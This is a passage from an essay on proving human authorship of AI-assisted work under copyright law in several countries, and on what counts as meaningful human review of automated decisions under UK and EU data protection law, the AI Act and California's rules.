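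If a defendant shows this, the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a woman writes a comic book and knowingly conceals that a machine drew the pictures. The Office would have refused the application she submitted, as it refused Allen's, so a defendant could argue that the whole registration fails, including her claim to the text. She could reply that the Office would have asked her for a disclaimer and then registered the text, which is roughly what happened with *Zarya*. If she lost the registration, she would still have the copyright in her words. She could register again and sue, but she usually couldn't recover statutory damages or legal fees for copying that began before the new registration.

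### Why the finished work is not enough

US courts often treat the creative process as irrelevant. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota*, a case about digital models of cars, the appeals court that covers Colorado wrote that "we look only at the final product, not the process". The government cites this passage against Allen, although the Copyright Office had repeatedly asked him about his process.

Effort does not count towards originality, but an examiner still needs evidence from outside the work to know whose expression it is. Nobody can tell from a finished picture whether a person or a program drew the helmets.

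That evidence can be simple. The Copyright Office asked Allen for the first image he had accepted from Midjourney and the version he had finished editing. An examiner can compare two such images to see what the human changed, without reading 624 prompts. The comparison shows little of the contribution of someone who made all the important decisions before the first output.

A complete and honest record can also defeat a claim. Ankit Sahni applied to register a picture called *SURYAST* and named an AI painting app as his co-author. According to Guan, Sahni explained that he had given the app a base image, a style image and a number setting how strongly to apply the style. The Office refused registration because the app had generated everything new in the picture. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* reports that a lawsuit over the refusal followed on 8 May 2026.

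### How courts abroad weigh the process

Chinese courts have gone further than American ones in treating the process of making a work as proof of authorship. Two early decisions differed on how direct the human's part must be. In 2019 the Beijing Internet Court held that content generated autonomously by software was not a protected work, because Chinese law protects only the creations of natural persons. Later that year a court in Shenzhen protected a news article written by Tencent's software. The court relied on decisions Tencent's staff had made beforehand, including what data to feed in, which templates to use and what would trigger an article.

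In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu had used the picture to illustrate a poem online. Li showed the Beijing Internet Court his prompts and settings, and demonstrated that changing them changed the picture. The court found enough "intellectual investment" in these choices to protect the picture. It asked whether Li's choices had shaped the image and reflected his own judgment, whereas the US Copyright Office would ask whether he had controlled the woman's face and pose.

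A court in Changshu reached a similar result in a case against the company Hangzhou Gaosi. The claimant had refined an image with more than 30 prompts and then edited it by hand. In the United States, those edits would also have supported a claim, but only to the edits themselves.

Claimants in China have lost when they had no original records. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect a designer's AI images of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because she could neither produce the original record of how she had made them nor generate the same images again. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claim over a picture of a cat-themed crystal pendant because the claimant had kept no record of the work and offered only a simulation done afterwards. That court, which had also decided *Li v. Liu*, still accepted that prompting could be creative, but it wanted evidence of what this particular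 person had thought, typed, chosen and changed.

A Czech claimant failed for the same reason in 2023. He told the Municipal Court in Prague that he had used DALL-E to generate a picture of hands signing a contract, but his only evidence was his own testimony, and the court dismissed the case. He might have lost anyway, because the court also thought that a prompt was at most an idea. Elmahjub (2025) explains in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* that EU law protects an "author's own intellectual creation", which must reflect "free and creative choices". A claimant needs some way to show that he made such choices.

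Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs takes a position between the American and Chinese ones. Its 2024 guidance says that the number of attempts alone does not make an image creative, but that repeatedly checking the output and revising the prompt in response might. A count of prompts would therefore prove little in Japan. A log showing each revised prompt beside the image that led to it would be much better evidence.

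In India, the relevant records may concern the AI system rather than the image it produced. Thaler applied there to register the image he had failed to register in the United States, and again named his AI system as the author. Indian law says that the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created". Thyagarajan (2026) reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* that the registrar identified that person as Thaler, since he had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs. The registrar also accepted that work made through AI could be original. The application failed because Thaler refused to correct the form, though it might have succeeded if he had named himself as the author.

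British law has a similar rule, which credits whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for a computer-generated work. Under either rule, a person could use records of training and configuration as evidence, but those records would not help an American applicant who had to show control over the image itself.

### Four kinds of record

People who claim authorship of AI-assisted work mostly rely on four kinds of record. Each can support an honest claim, but people can fake all four.

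| Record | What it can show | How someone could fake it | What makes faking harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt log | What the person asked for, and in what order | Write the list afterwards, or pad it with pointless prompts | A copy held by the AI provider that pairs each prompt with its output |
| Version history | When each passage appeared and how it changed | Retype AI text by hand, or use software that imitates typing | Drafts that the person sent to other people at the time |
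| Layered image file | Which elements the person painted, masked or moved separately | Trace over an AI image, or use software to split it into layers | The untouched AI output, saved before editing began |
| Later reconstruction | Whether the claimed steps could have produced the work | Search for steps that lead to a result already known | The original model version, settings and random seed |

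The seed in the last row is the number an image generator uses to produce its starting noise. Someone who runs the same version of Stable Diffusion with the same seed, prompt and settings should get almost exactly the same picture. This made Li's demonstration much stronger than a simulation that produces only a similar picture. It still doesn't prove who made the picture first, because many programs save the prompt and seed inside the image file, and a copyist who downloads that file can repeat the process. A dated post or email would help settle that.

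A record held by someone else is generally stronger evidence than one on the claimant's own computer. A programmer can put any date she likes on a code change, but she can't easily alter a copy that a colleague already has. Even an outside copy shows only that she typed certain words at a certain time, possibly copying them from another chatbot.

Authentic logs can also be less helpful than their owners expect. Suppose the stylist presents a conversation in which a chatbot proposes a new structure for the damp report, drafts it and suggests three improvements, and the stylist answers "yes, do that" each time. The log is genuine, detailed and long, but it is good evidence that the chatbot wrote the report and the stylist adopted it.

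Guan proposes looking for human authorship in four places: the specific creative constraints a person sets at the start, how they steer the process, how they select and arrange outputs, and what they edit themselves. For each, Guan wants both a record and something visible in the finished work. Requiring both is sensible, because a prompt log with 600 entries doesn't prove authorship unless somebody can point to what those entries put into the picture. Guan also says the framework leaves the law unchanged, but this is doubtful for the initial constraints and the steering. The US Copyright Office already registers selection, arrangement and edits, but it treats most constraints and steering given as prompts as ideas, which copyright does not protect.

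Businesses are starting to produce records with the legal test in mind. Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter* advises companies to build review stages that capture "creative judgment, not just quality control". This is reasonable advice for people who make creative decisions but would otherwise forget to write them down. It could also lead to pointless edits, because an editor who knows that each checkpoint needs a creative decision can swap a few adjectives, and the company's file will show human involvement at every stage. An examiner can guard against this by comparing the text before and after each checkpoint instead of counting checkpoints.

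The advice also shows why the same records may not prove both checking and authorship. The checker who compared every claim in the damp report with its source might have twenty pages of notes. Those notes would be excellent evidence of checking, but they wouldn't be evidence of authorship because the checker changed nothing.

### When contributions are too mixed to separate

Mukherjee and Chang think better records will not solve the problem for AI systems that plan their own steps, respond to the user and adapt to the user's apparent preferences. In their main example, a user asks a research agent for a report on a topic, and the agent chooses which sources to rely on and how to organise the findings. If she keeps praising peer-reviewed articles, the agent starts to favour them without being told to. Meanwhile, she picks up its phrases and ways of framing the subject. After a few weeks,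 an idea in the report might have come from either of them, or from both.

Some argue that a log of a person's exchange with an AI would list the inputs and outputs but couldn't show where an idea began. Counting edits or prompts instead would invite people to inflate the counts. Having one rule for separable work and another for mixed work wouldn't help either, because the parties would fight over which rule applied.

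Under a proposal called "functional equivalence", the law would treat human and machine contributions alike when nobody can separate them. Copyright law would presume that the person or organisation directing the work is its author. The applicant would have to name the person who started and directed the work, keep process records, and certify that a human had reviewed and approved the final version. An opponent could defeat the presumption with clear evidence that the machine had worked without meaningful human direction.

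The objection is right about ideas, but copyright has never depended on where ideas come from. A novelist who gets her plot from a remark on a bus is still the author because she wrote the sentences. In the research example, the agent wrote the sentences, and a version history would show this clearly. The US Copyright Office has even separated contributions within a single picture, as it did with Kashtanova's *Rose Enigma*.

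Some work is harder to divide between a person and a machine. A person rewrites a machine's paragraph, the machine tightens her version, and she restores half of what it cut. By the tenth round, a sentence may have her rhythm and the machine's vocabulary. A court with the saved drafts could still go through the changes one by one, but this would be slow and the answer would sometimes be arbitrary. As Mukherjee and Chang themselves note, courts have the same trouble separating protected expression from unprotected function in software. Courts still separate the two, though not always well.

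Functional equivalence would avoid that work, but it would reward people for making their writing impossible to separate from the machine's. For example, two people might each produce a report that is nine-tenths machine-written. One keeps the chapter she wrote separate, so she owns only that chapter. The other runs everything through the chatbot until nobody can tell whose words are whose, so under the presumption he owns the whole report.

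The requirement to certify human review would not prevent this. The person who approved the damp report without opening it could still save a short prompt log and sign the certificate. An opponent would then have to prove that there was no meaningful human direction, and a prompt asking for twenty pages on damp with a source for every claim might be enough direction. In such a case the proposal comes close to authorship by adoption, because the claim to authorship rests mostly on the signature.

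Elmahjub would instead resolve the uncertainty in favor of the public domain. Anyone who wants to own AI output would have to justify it, and the raw output would stay free for everyone to use. He would still allow protection for what a human adds.

The argument is therefore partly about who should lose when the evidence can't settle the question. Under current US law, the answer depends on the stage. An applicant who admits to using AI must identify a human contribution or be refused registration. One who conceals it will probably receive an ordinary certificate, and if she registers within five years of publication, courts presume that her copyright is valid until someone shows otherwise. This is roughly the presumption that Mukherjee and Chang propose, except that she doesn't have to keep logs.

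It makes more sense for the claimant to bear the burden of proof throughout. She was there when the work was made and can easily save the first output and a few drafts, which a stranger accused of copying has no access to. This will sometimes be unfair to people who did real creative work but kept no records, as the designer of the butterfly chairs may have done. They would lose less under a rule that let them claim whatever they could still show, even if it was only the difference between the machine's first image and the one they published.

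## What data protection and AI law require of a human reviewer

Data protection law gives people extra protection when a computer alone makes an important decision about them. That protection no longer applies if a person took a real part in the decision. An employer or a bank can therefore benefit from pointing to a human's involvement, just as an artist can gain a copyright by showing that a human did enough of the work. Regulators and courts have to work out whether somebody reviewed the decision or only clicked to approve it.

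The UK has the most detailed test. Since 5 February 2026, the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament did not define "meaningful", but the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains how it reads the word in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

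That guidance was still not final in early December 2026. The ICO (2026) took comments on it until 29 May, and the ICO's list of forthcoming guidance gives winter 2026 as the publication date. On 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's report on online advertising, still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The Information Commission had replaced the ICO as regulator on 30 September, according to the government's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

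A code of practice with more legal weight will follow. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write one on AI and automated decisions (*Automated decision making*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, 2026). The regulator takes such a code into account when it enforces the law (Rijo, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, 2026). The regulator spent October and November collecting evidence on AI agents for the code, so the details may change most for systems like the loan-servicing agent that proposes freezing customers' accounts.

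### Five questions about a review

Anyone who wants to apply the draft guidance to a particular review can ask five questions in order:

1. What is the decision, and does it matter enough to the person it concerns?
2. Did a human act before the decision took effect?
3. Could that human have changed it?
4. Did they have the information, competence and time to judge it?
5. Did they consider this person's case, and not only the design of the system?

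The rules on automated decisions apply only if the organisation made a significant decision about someone, so the remaining questions don't matter if it didn't. If it did, a clear "no" to any of those questions means that it probably made the decision by machine alone.

The ICO treats a conclusion as a decision if it follows some analysis and may affect what happens to a person or engage their rights. A shop's payment system that rejects a type of card does not make a decision, because it only applies a rule that a human has already set. A lettings platform that studies someone's rental history and behaviour and refuses to let them rent an expensive flat does make one. The decision must also have a legal effect, such as the refusal of a benefit, or a similarly serious effect, such as the refusal of credit or a job. A film recommendation would rarely qualify.

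This test doesn't apply to most of the signatures discussed so far. The housing charity's report on damp decides nothing about any particular person, so its four reviewers fall outside the test. If the charity used an AI system to choose which tenants receive emergency repair grants, the test would probably apply to every refusal. One process can also contain several decisions. When a screening tool rejects a job applicant, that rejection is already a decision, even if a panel of five people interviews everyone who gets through.

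**Did a human act in time?** The human has to act before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges it. The decision is solely automated, however carefully staff handle the challenge. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* uses confusingly similar terms for these two roles. "Human involvement" happens while the organisation is deciding and helps determine whether the rules apply. "Human intervention" is a review that people can request after an automated decision.

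The reviewer needs both the authority and the discretion to change the decision. A clerk whose screen offers only a "confirm" button has neither. If the clerk can override the AI's score but the manager disciplines staff who do so, the clerk has authority on paper but arguably not discretion.

Under the draft, reviewers should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should consider the data behind the decision. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the regulator now puts more emphasis on the reviewer's capacity than it did in earlier guidance.

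The statute also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics or predict their behaviour. The parallel rules for law enforcement impose the same duty under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018). The ICO's reason is that profiles are often complex, which makes them hard for reviewers to explain or challenge. A reviewer can easily see that a clock recorded an employee arriving at 9.40, but may not know why a model rated an applicant 43 out of 100 for resourcefulness.

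The ICO's list of criteria, which the regulator says isn't exhaustive, doesn't include the time a reviewer has for each decision. It should, because the employee who had 96 seconds for each account freeze could have had excellent training and full authority and still not had enough time to read the file.

The ICO expects reviewers to meet its criteria every time they make a decision about a person. If a manager checks only one rejection in twenty, the other nineteen are automated decisions. Entering the data doesn't count as review, and neither does designing the system, because designers finish their work before the system is used on any particular person.

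When an automated clocking-in system flags that an employee has been late a certain number of times, an HR manager who reviews the data and decides to issue a warning meets the requirement for human review. The manager does not have to disagree with the system or find an error. A reviewer who confirms every flag may be doing the job well if the flags are right.

### What the regulator found in recruitment

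The ICO tested its interpretation of the law on employers that use software to sort job applicants. It spoke to more than 30 of them between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. The employers volunteered, so they may not be typical. They were probably more confident than other employers that they were following the rules.

Most of the employers told the ICO that people made the decisions and the tools supported them. The usual tool scored each applicant for "fit" with the job, using answers to written questions or skills tests. A hiring manager then looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose who went through. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's report on recruitment, concludes that in practice employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to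 look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

In the ICO's case study, a tool marks every candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open each candidate's answers and was trained to review all the scores. She concentrates on the green candidates, reviews some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated.

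This manager had nearly everything a reviewer is supposed to have. She acted before the rejections took effect, could have changed them, had the answers in front of her, and had instructions to review everyone. But she gave the red candidates no real consideration. Her rejections of them were cosmetic sign-offs, because she would have accepted the tool's result for any of them.

Suppose 300 people apply and the tool marks 40 of them green, 60 amber and 200 red. If the manager reads every green file and half the amber ones, she gives 70 people a real review and the other 230 almost none, although the software may record 300 clicks by the same trained employee. Whether there was human review therefore has to be decided for each applicant rather than for the company as a whole.

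Some quick rejections are fair. If the job involves driving a lorry and the applicant has no licence, nobody needs to read the rest of the form, because the applicant fails a rule that the employer set in advance. The ICO treats such rules differently from a tool's own assessment. A low score for adaptability is an assessment of this kind, so a manager who wants to rely on it has to look at what produced it.

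By contrast, the ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when a recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles, including the interview answers, weighs the tool's recommendations, can consult CVs and other material, and then decides about each candidate. Such a thorough review removes much of the reason for buying the tool. The ICO recognises this difficulty, noting that such tools exist to reduce human labour.

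The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc in which 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals said they fully automated the rejection of job applicants, with no human review.

### Review properly, or admit that the decision is automated

The ICO says employers can either change their process so that a person meaningfully considers every candidate, or accept that the tool is making the decisions and apply the legal safeguards. Those safeguards require employers to give applicants information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human review it.

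Reading all 230 neglected files in the example would take about 19 hours at five minutes each. If the employer instead admitted that the tool had rejected these applicants, and 12 of them asked for a 20-minute human review, the reviews would take four hours. Those 12 might get a better review than from a manager on her hundredth file of the day. The other 218 would get no review, including people who didn't realise that anything had gone wrong.

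A review after the decision can also come too late to help the applicant. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a US advocacy group, pointed out in its comments on the draft that an applicant may win her challenge after the employer has given the job to someone else. An employer could avoid this by keeping the vacancy open for a week after sending the rejections.

Even an organisation that admits its decisions are solely automated may not be allowed to make them. UK law restricts such decisions when they use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The organisation then needs the person's explicit consent or certain grounds of substantial public interest. It also can't use "recognised legitimate interest", a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance, as its legal basis for automated decisions.

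For most other decisions, though, the UK reform has weakened the motive for pretending that a person decided. An employer that admits its software rejected an applicant can now keep using the software if it provides the safeguards. Before February 2026, that admission could have meant that the decision was unlawful. Some employers will still prefer to claim that a person decided, because the safeguards cost money and 91% of UK adults worry about computers making important decisions without human input, according to the ICO's impact assessment for its draft guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026).

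An employer who doesn't know which files its managers really read could offer the safeguards to every rejected applicant. The ICO recommends something similar for organisations that can't tell which people a decision will seriously affect. Offering the safeguards to everyone seems sensible for the employer in the red, amber and green example, at least until it can show who received a proper review.

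### Article 22 and the European cases

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) tightly restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, a reading that the European Commission later tried to change. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that can't use any of these exceptions needs its human review to be substantial enough that the decision no longer counts as made by a computer alone.

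Under the authorities' 2017 guidelines, a human review counts only if it is more than a token gesture and the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies a computer's profile to people and has no actual influence on the result, the decision still falls under Article 22.

In 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to companies that produce scores for others to use. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how the score worked, SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could not have obtained a full explanation from either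 company, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making the decision and the lender didn't know how the score was calculated.

The test in the SCHUFA ruling depends on how much the score influenced the result, not on whether somebody at the bank was free to lend the money anyway. This makes it harder for a bank to defend its process by pointing to an employee who could have disagreed with the score but almost never did. The test could also count against a careful loan officer who studies a file for an hour, concludes that the score is reliable, and relies on it heavily. The Court didn't say exactly how strong the reliance has to be, or how such an officer could show that she had made up her own mind.

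The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined reviewers' work more directly in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that employees on its risk team had investigated the cases and made the decisions, but the appeal court found too little evidence that their role had been much more than symbolic. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before the deactivations, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had.

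The most useful part of that judgment is about proof. The drivers could not know what had happened in an Uber office, and the court didn't expect them to. Uber had said that humans were part of its process, so it had to show what they had done. Article 22 did not formally require Uber to speak to the drivers, but doing so would have been good evidence that someone had looked for facts the computer didn't have.

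In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of almost €825 million against Uber, following complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low. According to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has stopped these practices but is appealing the fine.

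The fine is mainly about timing, so other companies may learn less from it than its size suggests. If the authority is right, the drivers lost their accounts before any human had properly considered their cases. Many companies now have a person review the decision before it takes effect. They will want to know how much that person has to do, and the 2023 Amsterdam judgment is more helpful on that question.

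### The AI Act and California's rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

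These duties don't bind anyone yet because the Act's high-risk rules have been delayed. The European Outdoor Group, a trade association, says in its notice *Council final green light on AI Omnibus* that the December 2027 date covers stand-alone systems used in employment, such as recruitment tools. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to those tools.

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its rules on automated decision-making technology. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output, must review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the technology hasn't "substantially replaced" a human and the rules don't cover it. According to Rijo, the duties apply from 1 January 2027.

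All these rules mix what a reviewer could have done with what the reviewer actually did, but in very different proportions.

| Rule | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the reviewer must actually do |
|---|---|---|
| UK draft guidance | Influence and alter the decision, and understand the system's logic, limits and risks | Review each case before the decision applies, taking account of the relevant data |
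| GDPR Article 22, under the 2017 guidelines | Change the decision, with the authority and competence to do so | Consider all the relevant data instead of routinely applying a profile |
| AI Act Article 14 | Understand, override and stop the system | Usually nothing in a particular case, but two people must verify a remote biometric match |
| California's regulations | Interpret the output and change the decision | Analyse the output and any other relevant information |

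Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, with some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from a system that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 allows a person to monitor the system and step in only when something seems wrong. But under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person must check each case for the decision not to count as solely automated. An employer could therefore satisfy Article 14 with a well-designed tool and an alert person monitoring it, and still be making solely automated decisions about every applicant the tool rejects.

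Requirements about what a reviewer could do are easier to check than requirements about what the reviewer did. An inspector can look at training records and software permissions, and can try the override button. Checking what the reviewer did requires evidence about individual cases, which an approval log rarely contains. A rule that covered only the reviewer's conduct would also make it easy to blame a hiring manager for neglecting candidates the software had marked red, even if her employer had given her one afternoon for 300 applications. Requiring competence, authority and enough time makes the people who designed her job partly responsible.

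### Do too many decisions escape the rules?

EPIC mainly objects that the UK draft covers too little. The group argues that if the safeguards apply only when no human is meaningfully involved, a company can avoid them by having "a human pressing a button while the ADM makes all the meaningful decisions."

Under the ICO's criteria, someone who only presses the button is not meaningfully involved, so the safeguards still apply. The ICO reached the same conclusion about a manager who glanced at the candidates marked red.

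The objection is much stronger as a prediction of what companies will do. The organisation is the first to decide whether its own review is meaningful, and it has reasons to judge generously. Most of the employers the ICO spoke to got the answer wrong, apparently without trying to deceive anyone. A rejected applicant is badly placed to correct them because she cannot see whether anyone opened her file. An employer who sincerely believes that a person decided also won't send her the explanation that the law requires for automated decisions. She may have to prove that the decision was automated before she can claim the safeguards, though only the employer knows how it was made.

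The figures on automated decisions have the same problem because they rely on what organisations report. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported making automated decisions. The ICO's impact assessment notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support" instead, and infers that true automation is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. That inference is hard to reconcile with the ICO's own recruitment report, published on the same day as the draft guidance, which found that the label was often wrong. The assessment also cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These answers don't establish that the checking was meaningful, since the hiring managers with the dashboards could have given them too.

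EPIC's objection also applies to genuine reviews. Suppose a biased tool gives a woman a low score, and a trained manager reads her file carefully, finds the score plausible and rejects her. The decision now falls outside the rules on automated decisions, although the tool's score may have been the main cause of the rejection. Experiments on reviewers' errors suggest this is a realistic worry. She loses the specific right to an explanation and a second look, which might have revealed the bias. The duties to use personal data fairly and lawfully still apply, as does discrimination law.

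One remedy would be to make the safeguards depend on how much the software influenced the decision, whether or not a human also reviewed it. The SCHUFA ruling goes partway toward this. California's regulator at first proposed to cover technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but later dropped this from the rules. The narrower rule has some merit. A broad one would apply to a bank manager who glances at a credit score before approving a loan she would have approved anyway, and people might soon ignore notices if every letter included one.

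A more modest remedy would keep the test but make organisations prove that they pass it, as the Amsterdam court effectively did with Uber. The ICO's draft guidance is softer because it says that organisations "should" keep a record of how a human took part, and the regulator uses "must", "should" and "could" to separate legal requirements from good practice. If the final guidance said that a decision without such a record would be presumed automated, the employer in the case study would have to produce evidence of human involvement for each red candidate or give all 200 the safeguards.

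## Where copyright tests fit oversight and where they fail

A copyright examiner and a data protection regulator both check what a person did before signing, not just whether they signed. They are looking for different things, so the same person can satisfy one and fail the other, as the housing charity's four reviewers show. The UK test for automated decisions doesn't cover their report on damp, but its underlying question, whether the reviewer would have stopped a bad report, still applies.

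| Reviewer | Author of any wording? | Would have stopped a false claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reader, who approved the file unopened | No | No |
| Stylist, who rewrote the prose and checked no facts | Probably, of the new wording | No |
| Checker, who compared every claim with its source and changed nothing | No | Yes, if the source contradicted it |
| Reviser, who compared every claim and rewrote the prose | Probably, of the new wording | Yes, if the source contradicted it |

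Authorship depends on where the words came from, which an examiner can see by comparing the AI system's draft with the published report. That comparison can't show oversight, because oversight depends on what would have happened if the draft had been worse. A reviewer who checks a sound draft and one who approves it unread return identical files, and they differ only in how they would have treated a draft with a flaw such as an invented survey.

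The table slightly simplifies the results. The stylist would probably have caught a garbled paragraph or a sneer at tenants, which is some oversight of tone. The checker tested the claims in the report and could easily have missed omissions, such as the landlord's legal duty to make repairs. The reviser's result depends on whether the checking comes before or after the rewriting. A reviser who checks first can later turn "damp may aggravate asthma" into "damp causes asthma", and the new claim goes unchecked.

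### Gates and switches

A person can be a necessary step in a process without overseeing it. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call a human "constitutive" if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution, and compare this role to a gate. A "corrective" human, whom they compare to a switch, stands outside a process that would run anyway but can prevent, change or override its output.

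On a well-known scale of automation, a computer that acts only if a human approves is one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step changes the kind of role the human has. If the human does nothing, an action that needs approval never happens, while an action that the human can only veto goes ahead.

If the charity cannot publish without a signature, someone who signs without reading can block publication just as the checker can. Under Baum and Laux's definition, an overseer must also be "systematically prepared" for the job and able to consciously monitor the system and step in, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI.

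They conclude that overseeing is always a corrective role, which seems to exclude the checker, whose signature is compulsory. Their example of a self-driving car suggests how the checker could still be an overseer. A driver who must confirm every lane change but can choose whether to override the route is a gate for lane changes and a switch for navigation. The checker is likewise a gate for publishing. The AI system finished the drafting alone, so for that process the checker is an outsider who can correct the result.

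Baum and Laux also explain how someone can oversee a system without changing anything. A monitor who rightly leaves an output alone has no effect on it, but would have prevented a defective one. They regard this restraint as a large part of effective oversight. Copyright has no equivalent, because a person who adds no expression has no claim, however closely they watched.

### Effort, limited claims and records

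Jason Allen spent 114 hours with Midjourney without gaining copyright, and hours of reviewing don't prove oversight either, because a reviewer can spend a whole afternoon on commas. But too little time can disprove a review, even though it doesn't disprove authorship. Twenty pages at 500 words a page take about 40 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so anyone who approved the damp report four minutes after opening it cannot have checked it.

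The copyright rule that people may claim only what they contributed also works well for oversight. In an example from the U.S. Copyright Office's brief against Allen, a publisher that adds an introduction and illustrations to an old novel has to disclaim the novel itself. A reviewer can similarly write "sources in chapters 1 to 4 checked, rent figures not checked". Such a statement from NSPE's Engineer A, who studied a report but skimmed the groundwater plans, would at least have warned the client about the plans. Reviewers also need to name the kinds of error they looked for, since the stylist and the checker both went through every page.

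A disclaimer has different consequences in oversight, however. The public may copy a picture that a copyright applicant disclaims, and nobody is worse off, but rent figures that a reviewer disclaims remain in the report and may still be wrong. Engineer A could not have met an engineer's duties by writing "not reviewed" across the plans and sealing them anyway.

Both tests also call for records made during the work, but usually different ones. Some scholars want journals to collect the prompts and outputs behind AI-assisted articles. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, written by journal editors who oppose the proposal, attributes it mainly to a fear that researchers will claim authorship of articles that a language model largely wrote. Two supporters, Teixeira da Silva and Daly, compare the prompts to the ethics approval for a clinical trial and hope to replace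 blind trust in authors' statements with "verifiable trust".

A complete set of prompts could help an editor work out who wrote the sentences, but it would be much less useful for checking whether the researcher had opened any of the cited papers. For that, the editor would want notes on each paper, the passages the researcher compared, and a list of the citations that turned out to be wrong.

People can also test an oversight claim directly by placing a known mistake, called a seeded error, among the real outputs given to the reviewer. But an authorship claim concerns past events, so a later experiment can't fully make up for a missing record.

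### Why approval sometimes counts

The Copyright Office's brief says that "approving the result is not enough" to make someone an author. Approval is also not enough for oversight if the reviewer would have approved anything, as the non-reader would have. But if the reviewer understood the output and could really have refused it, the copyright rule doesn't fit oversight, because approving good output is what an overseer should do.

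Allen's case shows the difference between authoring an image and controlling which one is used. He went through roughly 2,500 images and rejected nearly all of them, and he would presumably have rejected one with an obvious error, such as a singer with three arms. The art collector in the government's comparison has no copyright in the painting but does decide which painting to hang. Allen would easily have won a dispute over whether he controlled which picture the Colorado State Fair received.

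A button alone does not give a reviewer a real chance to refuse. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) mentions an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on, with too little information or too few options to be in control.

The refusal must also come in time and have an effect. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's chats with 159 statistics students. The tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. Students had already read the answers before the tutors reviewed them, so no tutor could have stopped one. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it change what students saw, and used it to update the assistant only once. The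 tutors stayed unsure whether their work mattered. A better interface made the task more interesting, but Faas and colleagues concluded that it could not connect the tutors' feedback to the assistant's behaviour.

A reviewer may also refuse an output and be ignored. If the checker objects to an invented survey and the charity's director publishes the report anyway, the checker did a proper review but the oversight still failed. Whether oversight works therefore depends partly on whether the organisation acts on the reviewer's objections. Authorship doesn't depend on this, because the stylist wrote the new sentences whether or not the charity prints them.

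### Facts and ideas

Copyright's split between ideas and expression does not carry over to oversight. Copyright leaves ideas and facts free so that others can build on them. A reviewer who checks a fact takes nothing from anyone, so there is no reason to ignore that work when judging the review.

Suppose a surveyor reads the damp report and notes in the margin that the problem is condensation, not rising damp. The two need different repairs, so the note could save a landlord thousands of pounds and spare a tenant another winter of mould. Under copyright law the note is only an idea, so it does not make the surveyor an author of the corrected report. The stylist could reword all twenty pages without correcting the diagnosis.

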